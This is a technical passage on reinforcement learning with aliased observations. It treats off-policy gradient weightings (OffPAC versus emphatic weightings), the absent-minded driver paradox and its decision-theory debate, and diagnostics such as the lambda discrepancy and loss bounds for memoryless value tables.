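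Any smooth update to a single parameter is the slope of some function, so an example of an update that is not a gradient needs a policy with at least two parameters. In the saving example, the update 2.5 − 3p is the slope of 2.5p − 1.5p², although this function has no natural meaning. Suppose instead that the learner sees the state and saves with probability x in rich and y in poor. If the update were the gradient of a smooth function, the x-update would change with y at the same rate as the y-update changes with x. With long-run weights and discounted values, these rates are −0.5 and −1 at x = y = 0.5, so no objective has this update as its gradient.

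*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted objective. The saving example fits this view. For a general discount factor, the update with long-run weights is

1 − 2p + γ(3 − 2p)

As γ approaches 1, this approaches 4 − 4p, the slope of the average reward. The learner becomes indifferent at p = 0.833 for γ = 0.5, at 0.974 for γ = 0.9 and at 0.997 for γ = 0.99.

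### The excursion objective

When another policy μ gathers the data, its occupancy offers a third set of weights. The excursion objective is

J(π) = Σ d_μ(s) V^π(s), summing over hidden states s

The excursion objective measures the expected return for an agent that takes over μ's run at a random moment and follows π from then on. Graves and colleagues consider this sensible when a system will actually make such excursions, for instance when it learns several short routines while doing something else. The objective is less suitable for finding a replacement for μ, because the replacement will begin in the start states and its own behavior will determine the state weights.

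With data from p = 0.8, the weight on rich is fixed at 0.8, and the formula for the best p gives (5 − 1.6)/4 = 0.85. With data from p = 0.2, the formula gives 1.15, which is above 1, so the best policy is to always save.

OffPAC, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm from 2012, aims at this objective but uses a shortcut. Changing the policy in one state also changes the values of all the states that lead to it. OffPAC ignores this second effect and simply uses d_μ(s) as the weights m(s). Given exact state-level values in the saving example, its update is

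0.8(0.5 − p) + 0.2(2.5 − p) = 0.9 − p

OffPAC therefore settles at p = 0.9 instead of 0.85. If it starts from the data-gatherer's policy, the objective rises to its maximum and then falls back to its starting value of 3.84.

The correct weights, called emphatic weightings, also count how much other states depend on a state:

m(s′) = d_μ(s′) + γ Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a) m(s), summing over s and a

The first term is the share of visits to s′ in the data. The second passes importance forward from each state to the states that the target policy reaches from it. Imani, Graves and White (2018) proved in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* that these weights give the true gradient of the excursion objective. In the saving example they are 0.8 + p for rich and 1.2 − p for poor, so the update is

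(0.8 + p)(0.5 − p) + (1.2 − p)(2.5 − p) = 3.4 − 4p

which is zero at 0.85, as it should be.

Graves and colleagues point out that the choice of weights affects the final policy only when the policy cannot treat each state separately, as happens with aliasing. If it can, every state's own update reaches zero at the optimum, so the weighted sum is zero for any choice of weights. In the saving example, the updates for rich and poor pull in opposite directions, and the weights determine where they balance.

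If the data come from the current policy, the emphatic weightings are its long-run weights divided by 1 − γ. The update 2.5 − 3p therefore improves, at each moment, the return of an excursion from the learner's current behavior, but it does not account for how that behavior will change as a result. If a learner instead fully optimizes the excursion objective, collects new data with the resulting policy and repeats, its policy goes from 0.8 to 0.85, 0.825 and 0.8375, and approaches 0.833. Running OffPAC to convergence in each round gives 0.9, then 0.7, and then a policy that always saves, after which the data contain no spending.

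### Where each learner settles

The table shows the results for the saving example. A positive slope means the learner or objective favors more saving, and a negative slope means it favors more spending. All the slopes fall as p rises, so a learner that takes small steps moves towards the point where its slope is zero.

| Learner or objective | Slope | Probability of saving at which it is zero | Average reward there |
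|---|---|---|---|
| One-step values, on-policy | 1 − 2p | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Discounted return from rich | 3 − 4p | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| Long-run weights, discounted full-return values | 2.5 − 3p | 0.833 | 1.94 |
| Excursion objective, data from p = 0.8 | 3.4 − 4p | 0.85 | 1.96 |
| OffPAC, data from p = 0.8 | 0.9 − p | 0.90 | 1.98 |
| Average reward | 4 − 4p | 1.00 | 2.00 |

One-step learning adds the same future value to saving and spending, so the first row is the difference between their average rewards, 1 + p for saving and 3p for spending.

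The return from rich, the excursion objective and the average reward are objectives with a peak. The other three rows describe points where a learner's policy stops changing. OffPAC's high average reward in this table is a coincidence of the data used. With data from p = 0.9, the excursion objective peaks at 0.8, while OffPAC settles at 0.7 and gets less reward.

Q-learning has no row because it doesn't respond to gradual changes in its own policy. It maximizes the return in the effective MDP built from the behavior policy's weights, and the resulting policy may not be optimal for any objective in the real environment. With data from p = 0.8, it learns to always spend. That policy returns 3 from rich and 0 from poor, the lowest return of any memoryless policy from either state, so no weights on the hidden states could make it the best choice.

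### Testing the weights on aliased states

OffPAC's error does little harm in the saving example, so Imani and colleagues designed an environment in which it does serious harm. Each episode starts in state S0, where action A0 leads to S1 and action A1 leads to S2. Either state then leads to the end of the episode. The policy cannot tell S1 from S2, but the best action is A0 in S1 and A1 in S2. The policy that gathers the data picks A0 a quarter of the time, so S0, S1 and S2 account for 50%, 12.5% and 37.5% of its visits. The best policy for the excursion objective picks A0 everywhere.

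Imani and colleagues started two learners close to that policy, with a probability of 0.9 for A0, and gave both exact state-level values, so any difference between them had to come from the weights. Over 30 runs, OffPAC moved away from the best policy, lowered its own objective and ended up favoring A1 everywhere. The learner with emphatic weightings improved until it reached the optimum.

If the right action gives a reward of 2 in S1 and 1 in S2, the maximum rewards in a version of the problem with continuous actions, then OffPAC's weighted reward at the aliased pair is 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 for A0 and 0.375 × 1 = 0.375 for A1, so its updates always push the policy towards A1. Once the policy mostly picks A1 there, going to S1 is no longer worthwhile, and the updates start to favor A1 in S0 as well. The emphatic weightings also count the visits that the target policy would make. They start at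 0.575 for S1 and 0.425 for S2, which gives 0.575 × 2 = 1.15 for A0 and 0.425 × 1 = 0.425 for A1, so the updates favor A0.

Emphatic weightings still lead only to a local maximum. With the same rewards, a learner that begins with a strong preference for A1 everywhere would keep that preference, because S1 then gets too little weight for A0 to have the higher value.

The 2021 paper by Graves and colleagues adds a proof that OffPAC's failure does not come from poor tuning. With a randomness bonus of any positive size, except possibly one value, OffPAC does not converge to a point where the gradient of its objective is zero. The bonus is included to ensure that such a point exists.

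Both papers also tested a parameter between 0 and 1 that blends OffPAC's weights with the emphatic ones. In the three-state problem, a value of 0.5 was enough to reach the optimum, and 0.25 gave a much better policy than OffPAC. Higher values needed smaller and more carefully chosen step sizes.

### The cost in variance

A learner cannot compute emphatic weightings without a model, but it can estimate them from the data as it goes. It keeps a running number F, called a trace, and multiplies each update by it:

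F ← 1 + γ × [π(a|o)/μ(a|o)] × F, where o and a are the previous observation and action

The trace does not require access to the hidden state, because it carries information from the past. In the saving example with data from p = 0.8, the trace averages 1 + p/0.8 after saving. Multiplying this by the weight of 0.8 on rich gives the correct value, 0.8 + p.

But the trace contains a product of probability ratios, which can become very large. With data from p = 0.8 and a target of 0.85, the trace has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of only 0.14. With data from p = 0.2 and a target of 0.8, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is 3.5. For the p = 0.2 data, the best policy under the excursion objective is to always save, and with that policy as the target, the variance grows without limit. Each consecutive saving action multiplies the trace by about 2.5, and the squared trace grows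 faster than the probability of such a streak falls.

The experiments show the same drawback. Imani and colleagues extended their problem to eleven states by putting long chains before the aliased pair. Learners that used the trace still did better than OffPAC, but they varied more between runs and fell clearly short of a learner that was given the exact weightings. The trace also contains ratios from older versions of the target policy, which adds another source of error. Graves and colleagues removed this error in a navigation task called Puddle World by recomputing all the ratios at every step, but performance improved in only one of the settings they tried. They conclude that variance was the larger problem.

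Optimizing for the start-state objective makes estimation even harder. The learner adds 1 to the trace only at the beginning of an episode, so the trace shrinks as the episode goes on. In the Mountain Car task, the policy that gathered the data rarely finished an episode, so the updates soon became too small to matter and the learner that used the trace hardly improved.

Graves and colleagues' remedy is to learn the average trace for each situation as a separate function, estimated by bootstrapping on the previous step instead of the next one. Across their experiments, this version did about as well as OffPAC or better, and it was less sensitive to step size than the version that uses the trace.

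This remedy lowers the variance but brings back some of the aliasing, because a function of the observation gives the same weight to every hidden state that shares that observation. Graves and colleagues note that if the function returns the same number everywhere, the method reduces to OffPAC. The saving example has only one observation, so the function can return only one number, and the learner would settle at 0.90 again. They tested a milder case in a virtual office where two rooms look the same but have their better goals in different corners. The direct estimates still did as well as the other methods or better in most settings, although with one of the two critics OffPAC learned faster at first and ended with a comparable policy.

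## A worked case with repeated visits: the absent-minded driver

When the same observation can occur twice in one episode, a full-return learner can count both visits or only the first. This choice makes no difference in the long run under full observation, but it changes the table of action values under aliasing. The absent-minded driver, a short problem from decision theory, shows how.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who sits in a bar and plans his trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area and has a payoff of 0. The second leads home and has a payoff of 4. If he takes neither, he ends up at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two intersections look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one.

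If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. Suppose he instead continues with probability p at each intersection. He reaches the second exit and takes it with probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope is 4 − 6p, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin gives 1.25.

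Random choice helps here only because the same observation can come up twice in one trip. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness. They prove, following earlier work by Isbell, that without absentmindedness some deterministic rule always does at least as well as any random one. In that case, the expected payoff is linear in the action probabilities at each observation, so one can switch to the best action at each observation in turn without lowering the payoff. The driver's payoff has a p² term because he uses the same probability twice.

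### Counting every visit or only the first

When the case is treated as a learning problem, the driver has one observation, "intersection", and the hidden state is which intersection he has reached. He repeats the trip many times with a fixed p and no discounting. He reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on a fraction p of trips, so the per-episode weights are 1/(1 + p) on the first and p/(1 + p) on the second.

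| Hidden state | Action | State-level value | At p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first intersection | continue | 4 − 3p | 2 |
| first intersection | exit | 0 | 0 |
| second intersection | continue | 1 | 1 |
| second intersection | exit | 4 | 4 |

A learner that counts every visit averages these values with the weights above:

continue: [(4 − 3p) + p × 1]/(1 + p) = (4 − 2p)/(1 + p)

exit: [0 + p × 4]/(1 + p) = 4p/(1 + p)

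The two values are equal only when 4 − 2p = 4p, or p = 2/3, which is the best plan. Continuing has the higher value below 2/3 and exiting has the higher value above it, so a learner that adjusts p in small steps toward the higher-valued action ends up at the best plan.

Now suppose the learner counts only the first time in each trip that it takes a given action at the intersection. Nothing changes for exiting, because a trip contains at most one exit. But a driver who continues twice has already continued at the first intersection, so the learner ignores everything it recorded for continuing at the second. The value of continuing becomes 4 − 3p. Setting this equal to 4p/(1 + p) gives

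3p² + 3p − 4 = 0

which has the solution p = 0.758. The payoff there is 1.308, about 2% below the best.

Nine typical trips at p = 2/3 show where the difference comes from.

| Number of trips | Actions | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | exit | 0 |
| 2 | continue, exit | 4 |
| 4 | continue, continue | 1 |

If every visit counts, continuing has ten returns, two of 4 and eight of 1, which average 1.6. Exiting has three returns of 0 and two of 4, which also average 1.6. If only first occurrences count, continuing loses four of its returns of 1, and the remaining six average 2. The estimates then favor continuing, although the driver is already following the best plan.

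Under full observation, the return after taking a in s has the same expected value on every such visit in an episode, so leaving out the later visits wastes data but doesn't change the long-run average. Under aliasing, the visit number carries information about the hidden state. Here the first time the driver continues is always at the first intersection, so the weight on that intersection is 1 for continuing but 0.6 for exiting. The driver follows one fixed memoryless policy, but the weights differ between the actions because counting only first visits leaves out every time the driver continues at the second intersection.

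Some programs count only the first visit to the observation, whichever action follows. Both action values then apply only to the first intersection, and they are 4 − 3p for continuing and 0 for exiting. Continuing has the higher value at every p, so the learner ends up always continuing and reaches the motel, for a payoff of 1.

### One-step learners

SARSA records the same value for exiting as the full-return learners, 4p/(1 + p), because the trip ends there and nothing is left to bootstrap on. The values of continuing differ. At the second intersection, continuing pays 1 and ends the trip. At the first, it pays nothing yet and leads to another intersection, for which SARSA uses the stored value V of the only observation. Averaging the two cases gives

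Q(continue) = (V + p)/(1 + p)

V = p × Q(continue) + (1 − p) × 4p/(1 + p)

Substituting the first equation into the second and multiplying by 1 + p gives V(1 + p) = pV + p² + 4p − 4p², so V = 4p − 3p². The value of continuing is therefore

Q(continue) = (5p − 3p²)/(1 + p)

SARSA's value for continuing equals its value for exiting when 5p − 3p² = 4p. Apart from p = 0, where the driver never continues, the only solution is p = 1/3. The payoff there is 1, the same as for always continuing. At the best plan, SARSA's value is 1.2 for continuing and 1.6 for exiting, so it moves the driver away from that plan.

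SARSA undervalues continuing for the same reason it undervalued saving in the earlier example. Under the best plan, the second intersection is worth 2, but SARSA uses V, which is 1.33.

V equals the expected payoff of a trip, as it does in any episodic task with a single observation. If an episode has N visits and a payoff of J on average, the effective MDP gives a reward of J/N per visit and continues to another visit with probability (N − 1)/N, so V = J/N + V(N − 1)/N, which gives V = J. A full-return learner that counts every visit gets a higher average, 1.6 at p = 2/3, because trips with two intersections count twice and only those trips have a nonzero payoff. The two kinds of learner agreed on this average in the saving example, but that proof needed the shares of the hidden states to stay the same one step later, which they don't when trips end.

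Q-learning replaces V with the higher of the two stored values. Let p now be the probability of continuing in the data. If continuing has the higher value, that value satisfies

Q(continue) = [Q(continue) + p]/(1 + p)

so it is 1 for any p above 0. This is consistent as long as 1 is at least 4p/(1 + p), which means p is at most 1/3. For larger p, exiting has the higher value, and continuing gets

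Q(continue) = [4p/(1 + p) + p]/(1 + p) = (5p + p²)/(1 + p)²

The updates shrink errors even without a discount factor because the trip ends. Continuing leads to another intersection with probability 1/(1 + p), which is below 1, so each equation has a single solution.

Q-learning therefore learns to continue if the data come from a policy with p below 1/3, for a payoff of 1, and learns to exit if p is above 1/3, for a payoff of 0. Data from the best plan, p = 2/3, thus lead to the worst result. At that p, the table shows 1.36 for continuing and 1.6 for exiting, but the 1.6 comes from exits at the second intersection, which a driver who always exits never reaches.

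| Learner | Value of continuing | Indifferent at | Payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full returns, every visit | (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Full returns, first time each action is taken | 4 − 3p | 0.758 | 1.308 |
| SARSA | (5p − 3p²)/(1 + p) | 0.333 | 1.000 |

### The dispute over what the driver should do

Piccione and Rubinstein weren't interested in learning. They thought the example was a paradox about rational choice. Suppose the driver has planned to continue with probability 2/3 and arrives at an intersection. He knew this would happen, so he has learned nothing new, and his preferences haven't changed. But he can now ask where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein argue that his beliefs should match the share of visits to each intersection if he repeated the trip many times, which makes them the same as the occupancy weights: 0.6 on the first intersection and 0.4 on the second.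 If he continues with probability p from now on, he expects

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

Keeping to the plan gives 1.6, but p = 1/3 gives the maximum of 1.8, so he seems to have a reason to abandon the plan. If he used p = 1/3 on every trip, his average payoff would fall from 4/3 to 1.

This formula is the excursion objective from the previous section, with data from p = 2/3. If the driver adopts p = 1/3, updates his beliefs to match and optimizes again, he moves to p = 1/2. Repeating the process takes him to 0.417 and eventually converges to 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein show that 4/9, which has an expected payoff of 1.19, is the only plan he would not want to revise in this way.

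The revised plan exits too often because the driver's calculation counts the second intersection twice, once as a place where he may be now and again as a place he may reach from the first. Continuing is better by 4 − 3p at the first intersection, and exiting is better by 3 at the second. A trip includes one visit to the first and, on average, p visits to the second, so the slope of the true payoff is (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p. Counting the second intersection twice instead gives (4 − 3p) − 6p = 4 − 9p, which is zero at p = 4/9.

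Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that a driver at one intersection can decide only what to do there. He can't decide what happens at the other one, because he isn't there. He also knows that whatever reasoning he follows now, he will follow at the other intersection too. The time to coordinate the two choices was in the bar. So he should hold his behavior at the other intersection at 2/3 and compare the two actions here:

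exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

continue: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to leave the plan. These are the two values in the every-visit table. Piccione and Rubinstein had already made the same calculation in their original paper, where they called it the "modified multiself" approach, and proved that the best plan passes the test in any problem of this kind.

Piccione and Rubinstein did not accept that it was the only correct way to reason. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to several responses, argues that if the driver needs some mysterious process to control a later choice, as the objection holds, it is just as mysterious that he should assume changing his mind now has no bearing on what he will do when he faces exactly the same situation again.

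They also offer a version in which the driver can clearly change his later behavior. A computer program picks his action at each intersection, and after each pick he can replace the program, for the rest of the trip, with one that continues with a different fixed probability. Suppose the program continues with probability 2/3 and the driver believes he would have kept it at any earlier intersection. Replacing it then seems better for any new probability between 0 and 2/3. But if he always accepts the replacement, he would not have kept the program at an earlier intersection. He sees the offer only at the first intersection, because the new program doesn't repeat it. There, switching to 1/3 is worth 1 and keeping the old program is worth 4/3.

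The figure of 1.8 is still the correct value of a single deviation from the old plan, but it is not a correct forecast for a driver who reasons like this on every trip. Readers of a full-return table don't have to settle which kind of reasoning is rational, because each entry is the value of one action at one visit, with the old policy followed everywhere else. That is the value Aumann, Hart and Perry ask about.

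The other responses changed the problem. Halpern let the driver revise his plan only at the first intersection, where 2/3 is still the best probability. Piccione and Rubinstein found this hard to justify, asking why the driver could infer that he is at the first intersection from wanting to change his plan, but infer nothing from being content with it. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, replaced the driver with two separate agents, either of whom may have to act first. When both behave alike, they continue with probability 2/3. But one agent can also always exit while the other always continues, which pays 2 on average and is impossible for a single driver with no memory.

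Grove and Halpern noticed that even the value of an unchanged plan seems to shift. In the bar, the driver would accept a payoff of 4/3 in place of the trip. At an intersection he would refuse it, because he now expects 1.6. The 1.6 is again an average over visits, which counts the longer trips twice. Probabilities also shift. One trip in three ends at the first exit, but only one visit in five belongs to such a trip. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann and colleagues point out more generally that absentmindedness can change probabilities without any new information.

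### Which beliefs fit the plan made in advance

The driver can also form beliefs at the intersection by counting trips instead of visits, splitting each trip equally between the intersections it passes. A share 1 − p of trips pass only the first intersection and a share p pass both, so the probability of being at the first is 1 − p/2. At p = 2/3 this is 0.67, compared with 0.6 when he counts visits.

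Philosophers know the two methods from the Sleeping Beauty problem. An experimenter tosses a coin and wakes Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and she doesn't remember any earlier awakening. Counting awakenings gives a probability of 1/3 for heads, and counting runs of the experiment gives 1/2. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls the methods generalized thirding and generalized double halving.

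They combine these beliefs with two theories of choice. Under causal decision theory, the driver assumes that his choice affects only the present visit, as Aumann, Hart and Perry do. Under evidential decision theory, he treats it as evidence about what he does at every visit to the same observation, past and future. For each combination, the table below gives the probability of continuing that a driver would not want to change, with the payoff in brackets. The middle row follows the reasoning behind the paradox, in which his choice also determines what he does at later visits but does not change his beliefs about earlier ones.

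| The driver's choice applies to | Beliefs from counting visits | Beliefs from counting trips |
|---|---|---|
| this visit only (causal) | 0.667 (1.333) | 0.743 (1.316) |
| this visit and later ones | 0.444 (1.185) | 0.500 (1.250) |
| all visits (evidential) | 0.528 (1.275) | 0.667 (1.333) |

Two combinations of reasoning and beliefs give the plan made in advance. If the driver reasons causally, he credits each visit with only its own effect, so his beliefs must count a trip with two visits twice for the effects to add up. If he reasons evidentially, he credits each visit with the effect of the whole policy, so each trip must count only once. He then averages the payoffs of trips under the new p, which gives 4p − 3p², the quantity he maximized in the bar.

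A bet in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper, restated here for Sleeping Beauty, shows how a mismatch can lose money. At every awakening, someone offers Beauty a bet that wins her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. If she believes in heads with probability 1/2 and considers each bet on its own, she accepts every time. She wins $1.10 after heads but loses $2 after tails, when she wakes twice, for an average loss of $0.45. If she takes into account that accepting once means accepting at every awakening, she declines, even with the same belief.

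Tewolde and colleagues give general versions of these results, most of which they credit to Piccione and Rubinstein and to a 2022 working paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. In any finite problem with one decision-maker, the best advance plan passes the test for evidential reasoning with halving. Any plan that passes that test also passes the test for causal reasoning with thirding. The two tests are the same if no observation can recur within an episode.

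The every-visit table works for the driver because its cells are proportional to the slopes of the expected payoff. If the probabilities of continuing, c, and exiting, e, are treated as separate variables, the expected payoff is 4ce + c². At c = p and e = 1 − p, its slope is 4e + 2c = 4 − 2p in c and 4c = 4p in e. Dividing both slopes by 1 + p, the expected number of visits, gives the two cells of the table. Tewolde and colleagues prove in general that the slope of the expected payoff for an action equals the expected number of visits times the value that causal reasoning with thirding gives the action. This is the episodic counterpart of the local improvement theorem for average reward.

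Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the modified multiself test to games with several players. They show that every finite game has a solution that passes the test, even though the usual kind of equilibrium may not exist in games with imperfect recall. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study how hard these solutions are to compute.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies similar ideas to Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one. If the predictor forecasts by simulating the agent, the agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation, much as the driver can't tell which intersection he is at. Causal reasoning may then also recommend taking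 only the closed box.

A plan can pass the causal test and still be bad. Tewolde and colleagues give an example with two observations. The first allows actions L, C and R and can occur twice in an episode, while the second allows X and Y. The sequence L, R, X gives a reward of 5, the sequence R, Y gives 1, and everything else gives 0. An agent that always chooses C and X gets 0. No single change of action helps, because the reward of 5 requires both L and R, and the reward of 1 requires both R and Y. With just enough exploration to fill its cells, an every-visit table would contain 0 for every action, so learning would not change the plan. The plan fails the evidential test, because keeping X but choosing L and R with equal probability at every visit to the first observation yields an expected reward of 5/4, the best possible. But always choosing R and Y passes the evidential test and yields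 only 1.

Finding the best plan is NP-hard even with a single observation, so there is probably no efficient method that solves all such problems. Plans that pass the causal test are probably easier to find, and gradient methods can search for them, but finding them is still hard enough that no efficient general algorithm is known.

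## Checking a learned table and correcting its weights

Anyone with a model of the environment can compute the occupancy weights and see what a table's values mean. Without a model, three checks can reveal that aliasing has distorted the values. The most direct is to run the policy derived from the table.

### Run the recommended policy

This check requires permission to run the greedy policy, which takes the highest-valued action at each observation. If the observations carry all the relevant information and Q-learning has converged, the average return following visits to an observation should equal the highest action value stored for it.

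In the saving example, the forecast of 4.8 for always spending is too high and the forecast of 2.4 for always saving is too low. A test run of always spending would quickly expose the error, because that policy earns at most 3 on the first step and nothing afterwards.

A match between the forecast and a test return is weaker evidence than a mismatch. With data from p = 0.49, the forecast for always saving is 2.98, and a test run that starts in poor returns 3. The agreement is a coincidence, since the return from the next step is 4, so it helps to compare the forecast with returns from several points in the run. Even an exact forecast does not show that the policy is good. For the absent-minded driver, Q-learning on data from a low p correctly forecasts a payoff of 1 for always continuing, but the best plan yields 4/3.

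### Relearn from different data

The next step is to gather data with a different behavior policy and run Q-learning again. Under full observation, the new table would match the old one, apart from sampling noise. In the saving example, switching from p = 0.8 to p = 0.2 reverses the ranking.

The values matter as well as the ranking. Data from p = 0.9 give 4.6 for saving and 5.4 for spending, both higher than at p = 0.8, but the ranking is still wrong. The most informative second data set usually comes from the greedy policy with a little exploration, since this is close to what will run. If the learner spends 99% of the time, the new table has 2.02 for saving and 1.04 for spending, which reverses the old ranking. But a reversal does not prove that the policy is bad. Always saving is the best memoryless policy by average reward, and data from a learner that saves 99% of the time still favor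 spending.

Relearning can't detect aliasing if behavior doesn't affect the hidden state. In the good-or-bad example, where the environment never leaves its initial state, the weight on the good state after the observation "good" is 2/3 under every policy. All behavior policies that try every action therefore produce the same table, even though earlier observations contain useful information that the table doesn't use.

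### Compare one-step and full-return values

The last check compares one-step and full-return values learned from data that the evaluated policy gathered. If they differ, the observations are aliased. This check doesn't require running a new policy, so it should be done first when running an untested policy would be dangerous.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* turns the comparison into a single number. It uses TD(λ), a family of estimators that average over targets with different numbers of rewards before bootstrapping. The target with n rewards gets weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, so λ = 0 is one-step learning, and λ = 1 gives full returns. For two settings λ₁ and λ₂, the lambda discrepancy is a weighted norm of the difference between the two tables. If each cell counts as often as the learner visits it, one version is

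√(average over visits of [Q^λ₁(o,a) − Q^λ₂(o,a)]²)

In the saving example at p = 0.8, the discrepancy is 0.28, the same as the one-step table's error. Using λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.75 would halve it, so values of λ that are far apart work best. With about 45 spending visits, spaced far enough apart to be independent, the gap of 0.56 between the two values of spending would equal three standard errors of the full-return estimate.

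The paper proves that if the discrepancy is nonzero for any memoryless policy, it is nonzero for all of them except a set of measure zero. Someone who picks the action probabilities at random will therefore almost surely pick a policy that reveals the difference. The proof uses the fact that the difference between the tables is an analytic function of the action probabilities, and such a function is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere. In the saving example, the discrepancy is

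½(3 − 2p)√(p(1 − p))

which is zero only if the learner always saves or always spends.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the discrepancy. At p = 0.99 it is only 0.05, but the two values of spending still differ by 0.50. The learner rarely spends, so this cell has little weight in the average. Comparing the tables cell by cell is therefore better.

This check has another weakness, which appears in the T-maze, where the color of the first square indicates which way the agent should turn later. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, the other arm gives 0, and there is almost no discounting. If a policy goes up at the junction two-thirds of the time, its expected return is 2/3 after a blue start and 1/3 after a red one, but one-step learning assigns 1/2 to both. If the policy goes up or down with equal probability, both starts have a true value of 1/2 and the discrepancy is zero. If it goes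 up with probability 0.51, each estimate is off by only 0.01. Purely random behavior, a common way to gather data, can therefore be the worst choice for this check.

The paper on the lambda discrepancy ran its own T-maze experiment with the policy that goes up two-thirds of the time. It gradually blended perfect observations with aliased ones in the corridor, at the junction and in both. The discrepancy was zero with perfect observations and rose with the amount of aliasing.

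A discrepancy of zero for every policy can mean that the table is fine. It is fine if each observation comes from only one hidden state, or if the hidden states behind an observation always occur in the same proportions, whatever came before. For example, if saving and spending both led to rich with probability 0.7, the past would give no information about the current state, and the effective MDP would predict the real environment correctly.

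But the same paper gives an environment, Parity Check, where every policy has zero discrepancy and the table is still misleading. The agent sees two colors in sequence, then has to go up if they belong to the same family (red and pink, or blue and cyan) and down otherwise. The agent can't infer the correct move from either color alone, so every observation has an expected return of zero under both estimates. The remedy is to add a small random memory and repeat the check. In the experiment, almost any random one-bit memory revealed a discrepancy. Known examples of this kind appear to be fragile, since small changes to the environment make the discrepancy nonzero.

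### How much return can aliasing cost?

A discrepancy shows that something is wrong with the values, but not how much return the learned policy loses. In the two-door example, one-step and full-return values disagree even though the current observation is enough to act optimally. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* gives an upper limit on the loss, compared with the best policy that can use the whole history. For ordinary Q-learning, the limit is

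2/(1 − γ) × [ε + γ × δ × spread]

The reward error ε is the largest gap between the expected reward given the full history and the average reward the table assumes for the same action. The transition error δ is the same kind of gap for the probabilities of the next agent state. If δ is measured by total variation, the spread is the difference between the highest and lowest values the learner assigns to agent states, because a wrong prediction of the next agent state matters only if agent states differ in value. The factor 1/(1 − γ) adds up the errors over future steps. The 2 appears because the table's values may be too high for the policy derived from it and too low for the best policy.

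In the saving example there is only one observation, so δ and the spread are zero. At p = 0.8, the table uses an average reward of 2.4 for spending, but a learner that has just spent is certainly poor and would get 0 by spending again. So ε is 2.4 and the bound is 9.6. At p = 0.2, the table uses 0.6, but a learner that has just saved would get 3 by spending, so ε and the bound are the same as before.

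| Data from | Learned policy | Bound on the loss | Largest actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | always save | 9.6 | 0.67 |
| p = 0.8 | always spend | 9.6 | 3.33 |

The bound is lowest for data from p = 0.5, where it equals 6. A reward of 3 at every step would return only 6, so the bound is useless as a guarantee. It also doesn't distinguish the best memoryless policy from the worst.

Adding the last action to the agent state reduces both errors to zero, and the bound with them. Kara and Yüksel study this effect for agent states that consist of the current observation and the last N observations and actions. They bound the expected loss by

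2c/(1 − γ) × [L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …]

where c is the largest reward or cost in absolute terms. To get Lₜ, start from two distributions over the hidden state at step t. One is the true belief at that point, and the other is the behavior policy's long-run distribution. Update both by Bayes' rule with the same N further steps. Lₜ is the expected difference that remains, under the policy that makes it largest.

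If this difference goes to zero as the window grows, so does the loss. This property is called filter stability, which means that the learner's initial beliefs stop mattering after enough observations. It may hold because the environment's current state depends less and less on its earlier states, or because observations reveal the hidden state. In the good-or-bad example, someone who starts with a probability of 0.2 for the good state and someone who starts with 0.5 reach 0.89 and 0.97 after five observations of "good", and both are above 0.99 after ten. In the T-maze, by contrast, a window doesn't help at the junction unless it includes the first square.

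In the saving example with data from p = 0.8 and a start in poor, the bound is 38.4 for a learner without memory and 0 for one whose window includes the last action. (Kara and Yüksel's definition of total variation is twice the one used earlier, so a gap of 0.8 counts as 1.6.)

Both are worst-case bounds, so they are most useful when the agent state is already nearly complete. If transition errors are negligible and rewards are never negative, the bound from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* guarantees a loss of at most 10% of the largest conceivable return only if ε is at most 5% of the largest reward. Kara and Yüksel's bound sums over future steps twice, so at γ = 0.99 it is uninformative unless the L terms are below about 0.005. Computing either bound also requires a model of the environment, which could be used to calculate the policy's return directly.

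Longer windows also need more data, and Kara and Yüksel note that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the window. With two observations and two actions, a table for the current observation has 4 cells, while a table with a window of five past steps has 4,096. For continuous observations, Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025) treat the information lost through binning as a separate source of loss.

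### Reweighting visits by earlier actions

If the data come from the wrong policy, one can sometimes repair the weights without collecting new data. The previous comparison of target and behavior policies used probability ratios to correct the actions after a visit. To correct the hidden state at the visit itself, one has to apply the same ratios to the actions before it. A visit at step t then gets the weight

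[π(a₀|o₀)/μ(a₀|o₀)] × … × [π(aₜ₋₁|oₜ₋₁)/μ(aₜ₋₁|oₜ₋₁)]

The probability of any path is the product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's. The environment's probabilities are the same under π and μ, so they cancel, leaving only this ratio. Visits weighted this way have, on average, the same mix of hidden states as the target policy would produce at step t.

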